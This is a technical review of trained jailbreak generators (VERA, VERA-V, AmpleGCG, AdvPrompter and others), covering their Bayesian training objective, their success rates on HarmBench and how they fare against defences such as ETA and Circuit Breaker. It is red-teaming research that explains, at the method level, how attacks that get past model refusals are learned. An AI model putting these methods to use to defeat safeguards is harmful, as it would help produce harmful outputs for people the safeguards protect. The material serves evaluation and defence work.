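Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the variety helps with defence. They fine-tuned the target to refuse the attacks from one method and then attacked it with another. When the target was trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded. Training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks reduced the GFlowNet's success rate to 0.03%, because Stable-GFlowNet's broader collection covered nearly everything in the GFlowNet's.

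The number of groups depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as one attack. These attackers could also choose what to ask for, so some of the variety comes from the subject of the requests. VERA fixes the request in advance and can vary only the way of asking.

### Earlier generators: AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter

The idea of training an attack generator is older than VERA. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) started from the observation that GCG tests thousands of suffixes and keeps only the one with the lowest loss. (This Liao is not the first author of *VERA-V*.) On 30 AdvBench requests, the lowest-loss suffix jailbroke Llama 2 7B Chat 20% of the time. Trying every suffix the search had tested raised the rate to 77%, with an average of about 12,300 distinct working suffixes for each request that succeeded.

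They traced many of the failures to the first token of the answer. A suffix can make the tokens of an agreeable opening likely on average while the most likely first token still begins a refusal. Once the model starts to refuse, it usually continues.

Liao and Sun then fine-tuned a language model on the working suffixes for 318 requests to write new ones for any request. The model generated 200 suffixes per request in about four seconds, and at least one worked on Llama 2 for 99 of 100 new requests. Most of the 200 failed, though, with only about 11 distinct suffixes working per request. Against GPT-4, the success rate never exceeded 12%, even with 400 suffixes per request.

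An attacker that learns a distribution of suffixes can jailbreak more requests but find fewer working suffixes for each. Liao and Sun compared AmpleGCG with 257 suffixes saved from a single GCG run optimised for many requests at once. With the same number of suffixes, AmpleGCG jailbroke slightly more requests (99% against 94%), and its suffixes varied more in spelling. But an average of 12 of its suffixes worked per request, compared with 30 of the saved ones.

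AmpleGCG's suffixes are as garbled as GCG's. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to write readable ones. Training alternates between two steps. First, a search builds suffixes from words the generator suggests, choosing words that keep the text natural and make the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The generator then learns to produce these suffixes directly. The search needs the probabilities the target assigns to words but not its gradients.

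Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised AdvPrompter's success rate on new requests from 33.4% to 87.5% on Vicuna 7B, and from 1.0% to 7.7% on Llama 2 7B Chat. These rates were measured by checking responses for refusal phrases, and a stricter judge lowered them by 10 to 15%. Paulus and colleagues also tried training the generator with PPO, but it performed poorly, so they left the results out of their main comparison. In 2024, it was therefore not obvious that reinforcement learning could produce a good attacker.

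For *VERA-V*, Liao and colleagues ran AdvPrompter on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the HarmBench requests. Its success rate was 28% as judged by the HarmBench classifier and 41% as judged by GPT-4o-mini, an average of 34.5%. They conclude that attacking a VLM through text alone is not enough. AdvPrompter also differs from VERA-V in its training and output, so the missing image is only one possible reason for the low score.

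Both generators need training only once and then work for any request. VERA trains a new attacker for each request, which lets the attacker specialise but takes much more compute when there are many requests to test.

### The distribution VERA tries to learn

Let $x$ be a prompt and let $y^*$ stand for the event that the target gives a harmful answer to the chosen request. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x\mid y^*) = \frac{P(y^*\mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y^*)}$$

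The prior $P(x)$ is the probability that the untrained attacker writes $x$. The likelihood $P(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ gets a harmful answer. The evidence $P(y^*)$ is the probability that a prompt drawn from the prior succeeds. The posterior $P(x\mid y^*)$, which VERA is meant to learn, is the distribution that would result from sampling prompts from the untrained attacker forever and keeping only the successes.

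Filtering in this way is too slow when successes are rare. VERA instead trains the attacker, whose distribution is $q_\theta(x)$, to imitate the posterior. The training adjusts only a small set of added weights, $\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the attacker is from the posterior:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(x)\,\|\,P(x\mid y^*)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log q_\theta(x)-\log P(x\mid y^*)\big]$$

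Nobody can compute this directly, because the evidence is unknown. Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

$$\log P(y^*) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log P(y^*\mid x)+\log P(x)-\log q_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(x)\,\|\,P(x\mid y^*)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $\theta$, so raising the first term on the right lowers the divergence by the same amount. The first term is called the evidence lower bound because the divergence is never negative.

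The bound has three terms. The first, $\log P(y^*\mid x)$, rewards prompts that work. The second, $\log P(x)$, rewards prompts that the untrained attacker might have written, which keeps them fluent. The third, $-\log q_\theta(x)$, is lower for prompts the attacker writes often, so it rewards spreading probability over many prompts.

VERA-V uses the same bound for pairs of texts. It renders one as text in the image and uses an image generator to turn the other into a picture.

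### A judge in place of the likelihood

The target's answers alone don't reveal $P(y^*\mid x)$. Even with the target's probabilities, computing it would mean listing every possible harmful answer. Lochab and colleagues therefore send the prompt once, get an answer $\hat y$, and use a judge's score between 0 and 1 as a stand-in:

$$P(y^*\mid x)\approx J(x,\hat y)$$

The usual judge is HarmBench's second classifier, and the score is its confidence that an answer is harmful. VERA therefore learns a distribution over prompts that this judge scores highly, including any that exploit its mistakes. In VERA-V, the judge compares the answer with the original request, so an attack can't get a high score just by replacing the request with a different one.

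Using a single answer also introduces a bias. Suppose a prompt succeeds half the time and the judge gives 0.99 to a success and 0.01 to a failure. The average score is 0.5, but the objective averages the logarithm of the score, so the prompt counts the same as one that always scores about 0.1. The attacker will therefore undervalue prompts with unpredictable results. Lochab and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from Vicuna 7B and found that the scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.107. The bias is probably small on that model, but it may be larger on one that refuses inconsistently.

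### How the diversity term changes the result

In practice, both methods multiply the second and third parts of the bound by a weight $\beta$. Together, these parts equal minus the KL divergence between the attacker and the prior, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log J\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(x)\,\|\,P(x)\big)$$

VERA's default weight is 0.8 and VERA-V's is 0.4. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible attacker looks like under an objective of this form. They were writing about fine-tuning chat models, but the mathematics is the same, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent proof. For a reward $r(x)$, the optimum is

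$$q^*(x)\propto P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

With $r(x)=\log J$, this becomes $P(x)\,J^{1/\beta}$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 recovers the posterior. A smaller $\beta$ shifts probability towards attacks with higher scores, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the attack with the highest score.

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, with judge scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. Before training, the attacker is equally likely to write each one.

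| What the attacker maximises | First input (0.9) | Second input (0.8) | Third input (0.05) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Score alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Full objective, weight 1 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 0.83 |
| Diversity weighted 0.4 | 57% | 43% | 0.04% | 0.86 |

The third row is each score divided by the sum of all three, 1.75. The last row is calculated the same way, but from the scores raised to the power of $1/0.4 = 2.5$, which are about 0.768, 0.572 and 0.0006.

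An attacker that maximises the score alone never produces the second input, even though that input works almost as well as the first. A developer who saw only the attacker's output would fix one weakness and miss the other. Korbak and colleagues emphasise that this collapse would happen even with a perfect judge and unlimited search, because any probability given to the second-best input lowers the average score.

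The full objective keeps both inputs, which lowers the average score by 0.07. Its value at the optimum is $\log 0.583 = -0.54$, the logarithm of the evidence, compared with $-1.20$ if the attacker always wrote the first input. The evidence is the chance that an untrained attacker's prompt succeeds, so it roughly measures how wide the weakness is. Neither paper reports an estimate of it.

The same paper also describes VERA as reinforcement learning, but there the reward is the score itself, while the main equations use its logarithm. With weight 1, using the score itself would produce the three inputs 43%, 39% and 18% of the time, so nearly a fifth of the samples would be almost useless.

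### Why the attacker may still miss part of the distribution

In the example, the attacker can match the posterior exactly. But a real attacker has to learn a distribution over an enormous number of texts, and its errors depend on which divergence it minimises. VERA minimises the reverse KL divergence, which runs from the attacker to the posterior. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains, in work on models that solve reasoning problems, that minimising this divergence tends to make a model settle on one kind of solution.

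This happens because the reverse KL averages over the prompts the attacker writes. It penalises prompts that don't belong in the distribution, but penalises missing good prompts only weakly. In the three-input example, an attacker that always writes the first input has a reverse KL of only 0.67. The forward KL, which averages over the posterior, would be infinite because the attacker gives no probability to inputs that belong in the distribution. Minimising the forward KL would give better coverage, but it requires samples from the posterior, which the attacker is supposed to provide.

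In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found this kind of narrowing in practice. They trained attackers with several methods, including GFlowNets and REINFORCE, which VERA also uses. Even attackers trained with methods designed for diversity mostly settled on a few kinds of attack that were easy to find. Three GFlowNet prompts in the paper are rewordings of the same privacy question.

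Their remedy is to periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far and restart the attacker from scratch, so that old attacks no longer earn a reward. To compare collections of attacks, they fine-tuned four small models on each collection and tested them against attacks from all the methods. On average, the models resisted 81.5% of attacks after training on REINFORCE's attacks, 91.0% after training on the GFlowNet's, and 99.7% after training on those found with the remedy. The remedy requires fine-tuning the target, so it would not work on a commercial model tested from outside.

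### Learning from samples

VERA can't use gradients from the target, and a sampled prompt is a list of separate tokens, which has no gradient with respect to the attacker's weights. REINFORCE, an estimator that Williams published in 1992, avoids both problems. It needs only the attacker's own probabilities and a number for each sampled prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[f(x)]\approx\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} f(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x_i)$$

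Here $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, and $f(x)=\log J+\log P(x)-\log q_\theta(x)$ in the unweighted version. The step makes prompts with a high $f$ more likely relative to those with a low $f$.

At the start of the three-input example, the attacker equals the prior, so $f$ is the logarithm of the score, which is $-0.11$, $-0.22$ and $-3.00$ for the three inputs. The first two values are above the mean of $-1.11$, so those inputs become more likely on average, while the third becomes less likely.

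The estimate is noisy when $B$ is small, because each batch contains only a few prompts. Liao and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed total of 40 prompts per request into batches of different sizes. Larger batches succeeded more often, even though they allowed fewer updates. Batches of two, with 20 updates, succeeded on 36% of requests, batches of four on 72%, and batches of eight, with five updates, on 80%.

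Both methods stop training as soon as the judge accepts a prompt. This saves queries, but the headline success rate then measures only whether the method finds one working prompt, not whether it has learned a distribution. If a prompt in the first batch works, VERA returns it without training the attacker.

Lochab and colleagues explain that stopping training early also kept the attacker from degenerating through too much optimisation. In theory, longer training should bring the attacker closer to a diverse posterior. In practice it can do the opposite, which suggests that noise, the judge's errors or the attacker's limited capacity matter a good deal. Neither paper measures how close the trained attacker gets to the posterior.

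### What training and the diversity term contribute

Both papers compare the trained attacker with a frozen one that gets the same instructions and at least as many attempts. The judge picks the frozen attacker's best prompt. Both papers also remove the KL term by setting $\beta$ to zero.

| Test | VERA | VERA-V |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attacker, best of all samples | 48.5% | 8% |
| Trained attacker | 94% | 66% |
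| Trained without the KL term | 76.5% | 62% |
| Trained with the best weight | 94% | 80% |

The comparison with the frozen attacker is strong evidence that training matters. In the VERA-V comparison, which used 50 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o-mini as the target, the frozen attacker succeeded on four requests and the trained one on 33. Neither chance nor the number of attempts can plausibly explain that difference.

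Most of VERA's improvement seems to come from learning from the judge's scores. Training without the KL term raised the rate from 48.5% to 76.5%, and adding the term raised it another 17.5 points. VERA-V's two tests can't be combined this way because the second apparently used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an easier target.

Evidence for the KL term is weaker. In VERA-V's test, adding it raised successes from 31 to 40 out of 50, a difference close to what chance could produce. Liao and colleagues also picked the best of four weights using the same requests. Weights of 0.8 and 1.2 gave 72% and 68%, so the exact choice may not matter much. VERA's rates of 48.50% and 76.53% do not fit the same number of requests, so Lochab and colleagues may not have tested every setting on the same set. The set was also easy, since VERA did not exceed 72% on any model in the main HarmBench test.

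Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the rewards for both fluency and variety, so the drop in success could come from losing either. Both papers attribute the drop partly to the attacker collapsing onto a few prompts, but they report only success rates for this test. Measuring how varied the attacks were at each value of $\beta$ would have tested that explanation directly.

Other changes had smaller effects. VERA's success rate fell from 94% to 90% when Lochab and colleagues replaced Vicuna 7B with Mistral 7B as the attacker, and to 85% with Llama 3 8B. It fell to 83% when they trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of the HarmBench classifier. They attribute this drop to GPT-4o-mini's less reliable scores, but the HarmBench classifier may also have an advantage because it resembles the one that does the final scoring.

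Liao and colleagues also claim that learning text and images jointly is essential to VERA-V. The attack succeeded on 66% to 70% of requests with rendered text alone, 34% with generated pictures alone, and 80% with both. Combining them therefore seems to help, although 70% and 80% differ by only five requests. The test doesn't show that the attacker has learned which text goes with which picture. Shuffling the pairs within each request, or training the two parts separately, would show whether the pairing matters.

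### How varied the attacks are

Both papers measure the variety of attacks with self-BLEU. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures the fraction of short word sequences in one text that also occur in another. Self-BLEU compares each attack with the other attacks on the same request. A value of 1 means the attacks are copies of each other, and 0 means they have no such sequences in common.

For VERA-V, Liao and colleagues trained the attacker for five steps on each request in a random set, froze it, and sampled 100 attacks. Self-BLEU was 0.443 for the texts and 0.447 for the image descriptions, and the attack success rate was 70%. They conclude that the attacker produces several kinds of attack instead of collapsing onto one.

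A value of about 0.44 rules out simple copying, but Liao and colleagues report no baseline to compare it with. They explain that they tested only VERA-V because earlier multimodal methods can't produce 100 variations for one request. They could have compared it with their own frozen attacker, or with the attacker trained without the KL term. Without such a comparison, it isn't clear whether training made the attacks more or less varied.

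Lochab and colleagues found that VERA's attacks overlapped less with one another than GPTFuzzer's or AutoDAN's did. Those two methods alter long templates, so their prompts share many words even when the changes are important.

Word overlap is also an indirect measure of variety. "How do I bake bread?" and "What is the method for making a loaf?" share no words but ask for the same thing. An attacker could score well on self-BLEU by rewording one idea many times. A developer who wants to know how many separate weaknesses a model has would learn more from grouping attacks by meaning, as Kwon and colleagues did, or from testing whether training the model against some attacks stops the others. The two VERA papers do neither.

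### Are the attacks independent of human templates?

Lochab and colleagues describe VERA as "naturally future-proof" because it doesn't depend on manually written prompts. If a developer blocks every known template, VERA should still work. They have some evidence for this, including their seed-removal test, in which GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN fell behind VERA without the templates that already worked.

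VERA draws on human ideas through the attacker's instruction, which lists strategies that people wrote, including role play, the basis of many templates from 2023. VERA-V's instruction has a similar list, along with a worked example of an attack, picked at random from a small collection each time the attacker writes.

VERA-V also relies on fixed material in the attack itself. Every attack sends the target the same typed message, which Liao and colleagues took from CS-DJ along with the method for choosing unrelated pictures. The message contributed to CS-DJ's success too. A developer could learn to recognise the message or the fixed layout of the image, the same objection Liao and colleagues raise against earlier templates.

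The objective also ties the attacks to this material. The prior is the untrained attacker, presumably with the same instruction, so the second part of the bound rewards prompts that a model following the list would have written. Suppose the untrained attacker writes one prompt once in a million samples and another once in a hundred. Even if the first always works and the second works only 10% of the time, the second is 1,000 times as likely under the posterior. A new kind of attack may therefore be rare in the distribution even if it is very effective.

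Kwon and colleagues measured a similar effect. They found 14 to 20 distinct attacks when they tied their attackers to a reference model in this way, and 67 to 108 when they only excluded text that was too unnatural. With neither restriction they found none, because the attackers learned to produce gibberish that fooled the judge. Some protection against gibberish is therefore necessary, but tying attackers to the starting model leaves far fewer distinct attacks than excluding unnatural text does.

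Liao and colleagues report that VERA-V's attacks have a BLEU score of only 0.0001 against the attacker's instruction, and conclude that the attacker finds new strategies. BLEU measures word overlap, so the score shows only that the attacker doesn't copy the instruction's wording; it could still reuse the ideas. VERA's similar test has the same limitation. Comparing the attacks with the worked examples, which are themselves attacks, would have been more informative.

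The frozen attacker is better evidence because it had the same strategies and examples as the trained one, yet succeeded on only 8% of requests against GPT-4o-mini. The human-written material was clearly not enough by itself. But training may have taught the attacker which of the listed strategies to use and how to use them well, without leading it to any new ones. Removing the list, or having people label the strategy behind each successful attack, would help settle this.

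VERA doesn't depend on any particular template text, so blocking known texts is unlikely to stop it. The papers claim more than the evidence supports, because it is still unknown whether VERA would work against a defence that covers the familiar strategies in general.

### What the methods cost and when they fail

Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that VERA must train a new attacker for each request. With up to ten rounds of 32 prompts, it can send the target 320 prompts per request, or 128,000 for HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. VERA-V sends at most 40 per request in its standard setting. After training, generating new attacks takes little compute, but testing each one still requires a response from the target and a verdict from the judge. On a commercial service, those queries may cost more than the training.

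An attacker that works for many requests could reduce the computation needed, and Lochab and colleagues suggest this as future work. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter already generate suffixes this way. But such a generator might rely on a few general tricks and miss weaknesses specific to one request, as Lochab and colleagues find with an earlier attacker trained for general use.

A harder problem arises when the target refuses every prompt. If every answer in a batch scores 0.01, $\log J$ is $-4.6$ for each, and the attacker cannot use the scores to choose between prompts. Any update then comes from sampling noise or the pull towards the prior. Lochab and colleagues report that this slows learning most on the most robust models.

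GCG has an advantage here because its loss is computed from the target's probabilities, so it can fall even while the model still refuses. This may partly explain why GCG succeeded about three times as often as VERA on Llama 2 7B Chat. A low success rate for VERA on a well-defended model can therefore mean that the model has few weaknesses, or that the attacker never came close enough to one to start learning.

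## Do the published comparisons support the claims made for newer methods?

The published comparisons only partly support the claims. VERA beats the other black-box text attacks in its main test, but its lead over GCG comes almost entirely from one model, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG. VERA-V does far better than three image templates, especially on GPT-4o, but its main comparison leaves out gradient-based attacks and all other attacks that adapt to the target's refusals. The adaptive attacks are the most likely to come close to VERA-V.

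### VERA against GCG and the black-box text attacks

Lochab and colleagues compare VERA with GCG, two variants of GCG and four older optimisers. They took these baselines from the HarmBench leaderboard, so the GCG figures are the ones Mazeika and colleagues had published. They ran VERA on the same 400 text behaviours with the same final classifier, which makes this comparison cleaner than most. The results cover the six open models. TAP-T, the strongest competing black-box method on average, reuses prompts that TAP developed against GPT-4.

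| Target model | Plain request | GCG | TAP-T | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.8% | 32.5% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.8% | 30.0% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3% | 65.5% | 59.8% | 70.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.8% | 61.5% | 58.5% | 64.8% |
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0% | 46.0% | 60.3% | 72.0% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 54.3% | 63.5% |
| Average of all six | 16.7% | 40.2% | 41.5% | 50.4% |
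| Average without R2D2 | 17.1% | 47.1% | 38.9% | 47.7% |

R2D2 was trained against GCG, so GCG's 5.5% success rate there is weak evidence of how it does on other models. Without R2D2, VERA's ten-point lead over GCG shrinks to 0.6 points. Lochab and colleagues write that VERA beats GCG on five of seven open models, but their table has six, and VERA leads on four. Two of those leads, on Vicuna and Baichuan, are small enough that they could be due to chance with 400 requests. Their conclusion also gives VERA's top success rate as 78.6%, but the highest figure in the table is 72.0%.

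Matching GCG is still a good result for an attack that uses only the target's answers. GCG is far ahead on Llama 2 7B, while VERA is far ahead on Orca 2, so a developer who has the weights would learn more from running both.

A smaller test on 50 AdvBench requests reverses the order on Llama 2 7B, where VERA succeeded on eight requests (16%) and GCG on five (10%). This is weak evidence, because the gap is only three requests and a keyword rule determined success. Lochab and colleagues write that VERA outperformed all earlier methods on Vicuna in this test, but GPTFuzzer did better.

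The claim that VERA outperforms black-box attacks is better supported. VERA scores higher than every black-box attack tested on all eight targets, including GPT-3.5 (53.3%, against 47.5% for TAP-T, the next best) and Gemini Pro (48.5%, against 38.8% for TAP, the next best). The comparison may favor VERA, though, because TAP-T never adapts to the model under test, whereas VERA can send that model 320 prompts per request. PAIR and TAP do adapt, but they used a weaker attacker model than usual in these tests. Lochab and colleagues left out AutoDAN-Turbo, a more recent rival, because they could not reproduce its results.

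GCG could be applied to the two closed models only through transferred suffixes. On Gemini Pro, these succeeded on 18.0% of requests, the same rate as the plain requests.

### What VERA-V's main comparison contains

Liao and colleagues ran three baselines in their main test: FigStep, HADES and CS-DJ. The table gives the average of their two judges' scores.

| Requests and attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
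|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: FigStep | 21.5% | 59.75% | 9.0% | 0% |
| HarmBench: HADES | 46.75% | 51.5% | 3.75% | 4.0% |
| HarmBench: CS-DJ | 53.0% | 59.5% | 30.75% | 14.0% |
| HarmBench: VERA-V | 72.0% | 76.5% | 60.5% | 67.75% |
| HADES dataset: FigStep | 7.5% | 36.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| HADES dataset: HADES | 50.5% | 55.25% | 5.0% | 4.75% |
| HADES dataset: CS-DJ | 65.0% | 65.5% | 36.5% | 21.0% |
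| HADES dataset: VERA-V | 80.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 53.75% higher" is the gap in percentage points between VERA-V and CS-DJ on GPT-4o with HarmBench. A gap that large on 200 requests can't be due to chance. On the two open models, VERA-V leads the best template by a more ordinary 15 to 19 points.

The tables do not include results for sending the plain request without an attack. This probably matters little for GPT-4o, since Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *JPRO*, counted 2% as successes when they sent it 200 HarmBench requests as plain text.

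The tables also contain no gradient-optimised suffix and no attack that relies on a gradient-optimised image alone. Liao and colleagues exclude white-box attacks because testers can't use them on closed models, and add that image perturbations do worse than typographic attacks. Other studies mostly support this for closed models. In *Dressed in Authority*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried Qi and colleagues' kind of optimised image on GPT-4o, and it succeeded 1.2% of the time. Cui and colleagues, who built UltraBreak, found that the same method did worse than asking directly on three small commercial models, where its success rate averaged 11.5%, compared with 20% for the plain requests. Including such a weak baseline would only have made VERA-V look better.

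The argument doesn't cover the two open models, whose weights anyone can download. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every open VLM they attacked individually within 500 steps, so an image optimised directly on Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3 would quite possibly have beaten VERA-V's 72.0% and 76.5%. Nobody has published that test on the same requests. The nearest evidence comes from Cui and colleagues' UltraBreak image, which was made on Qwen2-VL and transferred to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It succeeded on 60.3% of 315 SafeBench requests, compared with 54.0% for FigStep and 14.3% for the plain requests. UltraBreak appeared in February 2026, probably too late for Liao and colleagues to include.

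### The rivals that Liao and colleagues left out

Liao and colleagues explain why they left three methods out of their comparison. Arondight trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to write toxic text and pairs that text with altered images, but its code isn't public. TRUST-VLM refines its attacks using the target model's answers, but it works from preset scenarios and can't be aimed at an arbitrary request. They tried to run JPS, which combines an altered image with steering text, but gave up because it needed too much memory and the code failed in several places.

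These reasons, including missing code, are fair. But the list omits IDEATOR and Visual-RolePlay, both of which Liao and colleagues cite. IDEATOR is the more important omission because it has the same access to feedback as VERA-V but needs no training. It uses one VLM to attack another, rewriting the image and text after each answer.

Zhou and colleagues ran both on HarmBench while testing their own attack, JPRO, which divides the work among four language-model agents and also needs no training.

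| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 43.5% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Visual-RolePlay | 34.5% | 19.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| IDEATOR | 53.0% | 68.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| JPRO | 71.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 67.0% |

If IDEATOR had scored about 50% on GPT-4o in VERA-V's test, the headline gain would have been about 18 points. JPRO's 65.5% is close to VERA-V's 67.75%, and on GPT-4o-mini both untrained attacks score higher than VERA-V's 60.5%.

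The two papers' figures shouldn't be combined in one ranking. FigStep is a fixed attack, yet on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it scores 43.5% with Zhou and colleagues and 21.5% with Liao and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as a success only if their judge, GPT-4o, gives it the top score of five. That sounds stricter, so their higher figure must come from something else in the set-up. The 22-point gap for the same attack is larger than most of the differences a reader would want to interpret. The two tables do show that the templates are weak baselines on GPT-4o and that adaptive attacks of several designs beat them by a wide margin, but they don't show that VERA-V beats the other adaptive attacks.

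### Unequal numbers of tries

VERA-V can query the target up to 40 times per request and trains on the judge's scores as it runs, while the templates get one attempt. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from the number of tries.

Zhou and colleagues tested JPRO, an adaptive attack, using GPT-4o and 2,000 harmful questions. They measured how strongly the attack is affected by the number of plans it makes for each request and the number of turns it spends on each plan.

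| | One turn per plan | Seven turns per plan |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| Five plans | 15.5% | 61.0% |

With one plan and one turn, JPRO does worse than FigStep, which scored 13.9% on the same questions. JPRO's default setting allows a nominal 35 turns, close to VERA-V's 40 queries. The experiment can't separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of feedback, because each later turn adds both.

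Templates benefit from repetition as well. In Yang and colleagues' test on the HADES dataset, allowing six runs instead of one raised CS-DJ's rate on GPT-4o from 42.2% to 65.9%. VERA-V scored 73.5% on 100 of the same instructions with up to 40 tries. It would be wrong to extrapolate CS-DJ's rate to 40 tries with the formula for independent attempts. At 42.2% per try, six independent tries would give

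$$1-(1-0.422)^6 \approx 96\%$$

and the measured figure was 30 points lower, since the same instructions tend to fail again and again. Someone would have to run the test.

CS-DJ, the strongest baseline in VERA-V's tables, scores much lower there than in the paper that introduced it. Liao and colleagues measured 21.0% on GPT-4o and 36.5% on GPT-4o-mini, while Yang and colleagues reported single-run averages of 42.2% and 57.8%. For HADES, the two papers agree to within about a point on both models. The judge, the model version or the way Liao and colleagues ran CS-DJ could explain the difference.

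VERA-V's own transfer test comes closest to a fair comparison. Liao and colleagues optimised attacks on one model and then sent them to the others, so the attacker got no feedback from the models being tested. The published rates are consistent with a denominator of 200, so they seem to cover every request, not just those that had worked on the first model. Liao and colleagues don't say which judge scored the transfer results, so the table gives both judges' scores for the other two columns, with the HarmBench classifier's first.

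| Target | CS-DJ | VERA-V, optimised on another model | VERA-V, optimised on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5%, 55.5% | 57.0% to 66.5% | 73.0%, 71.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.0%, 65.0% | 36.5% to 66.0% | 74.5%, 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5%, 41.0% | 16.5% to 25.0% | 60.0%, 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.5%, 18.5% | 27.5% to 43.0% | 65.0%, 70.5% |

On GPT-4o, the transferred attacks still beat CS-DJ under either judge. On GPT-4o-mini they do no better than CS-DJ, and on InternVL3 the result depends on the source model. Most of VERA-V's lead on GPT-4o-mini therefore comes from attacking the target directly. The number of attempts alone probably doesn't explain this lead, because the frozen attacker succeeded on only 8% of requests there with at least as many attempts. Learning from the target is a useful ability, and a tester who can query the model should use it. But the whole gap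 in the main tables is attributed to VERA-V's design, and the tables still don't include a template with 40 varied attempts.

VERA's published transfer rates for prompts optimised on Llama 2 7B apparently cover only attacks that had already succeeded on that model. The rate on Vicuna is 62.8%, but all the rates in that row fit a denominator of 43, which is the number of requests VERA had succeeded on with Llama 2 7B.

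For VERA, the choice of budget also changes the ranking. With 100 prompts per request on Vicuna, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN were slightly ahead when they kept their normal seeds. With 1,250 seconds per request, VERA produced over five times as many successful attacks as GPTFuzzer and 2.5 times as many as AutoDAN. VERA writes its prompts in parallel, so it sends the target more queries in the same time. Lochab and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable in return for covering more weaknesses, but a tester who pays a commercial service for each query may disagree. The count also includes all successful attacks, whether or not they differ from one another.

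### The shared judge

VERA and VERA-V both train with HarmBench's second classifier, and the main HarmBench classifier then scores the results. The classifiers have different base models, but the same team built them to apply the same criteria, so an attack could learn to exploit mistakes that both make. VERA's main test uses no other judge. VERA-V's also uses GPT-4o-mini, whose average success rate for VERA-V across the eight combinations of model and dataset is slightly higher (75.1%) than the HarmBench classifier's (72.6%). So there is no sign that the classifiers' shared origin inflated VERA-V's rates.

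The size of the lead depends on the judge. In attacks on GPT-4o-mini using HarmBench requests, VERA-V is ahead of CS-DJ by 39.5 points with the HarmBench classifier as the judge and by 20 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The algorithms also return the prompt with the best judge score. Scoring a new answer to that prompt would be a stricter test than scoring the answer that got it selected, because the original answer may have scored well by chance.

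### Scores under defences

Liao and colleagues tested three defences on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 50 HarmBench requests. One looks for harmful text in the image, BlueSuffix cleans the input and adds protective text, and ETA checks and corrects the model's answers during generation.

| Defence | FigStep | CS-DJ | VERA-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 62% | 80% |
| Text detection | 8% | 50% | 70% |
| BlueSuffix | 12% | 58% | 72% |
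| ETA | 14% | 14% | 22% |

VERA-V has the highest success rate in every row of the table. Liao and colleagues also write that it loses substantially less than CS-DJ and HADES do, but the table omits HADES and doesn't support the claim for CS-DJ. VERA-V's success rate falls two points less than CS-DJ's under text detection, but four points more under BlueSuffix and ten points more under ETA. With ETA, VERA-V succeeds on 11 of the 50 requests and CS-DJ on seven, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger finding is that ETA removed nearly three-quarters of VERA-V's successes. The table doesn't show how often the defences block harmless requests.

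Lochab and colleagues tested VERA against five defences: a perplexity filter, Llama Guard (applied here to the prompt), Circuit Breaker, SmoothLLM and RA-LLM. Circuit Breaker interrupts the model when its internal activations look harmful. SmoothLLM and RA-LLM alter the prompt at random, because fragile attacks stop working when a few characters or tokens change.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | VERA |
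|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna 7B) | 65.5% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Perplexity filter (Vicuna 7B) | 21.5% | 48.8% | 58.9% |
| None (Llama 3 8B) | 34.0% | 12.8% | 38.3% |
| Circuit Breaker (Llama 3 8B) | 0% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Llama Guard | 5.06% | 6.25% | 17.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 41.77% | 95.0% | 58.75% |
| RA-LLM | 3.79% | 0% | 2.5% |

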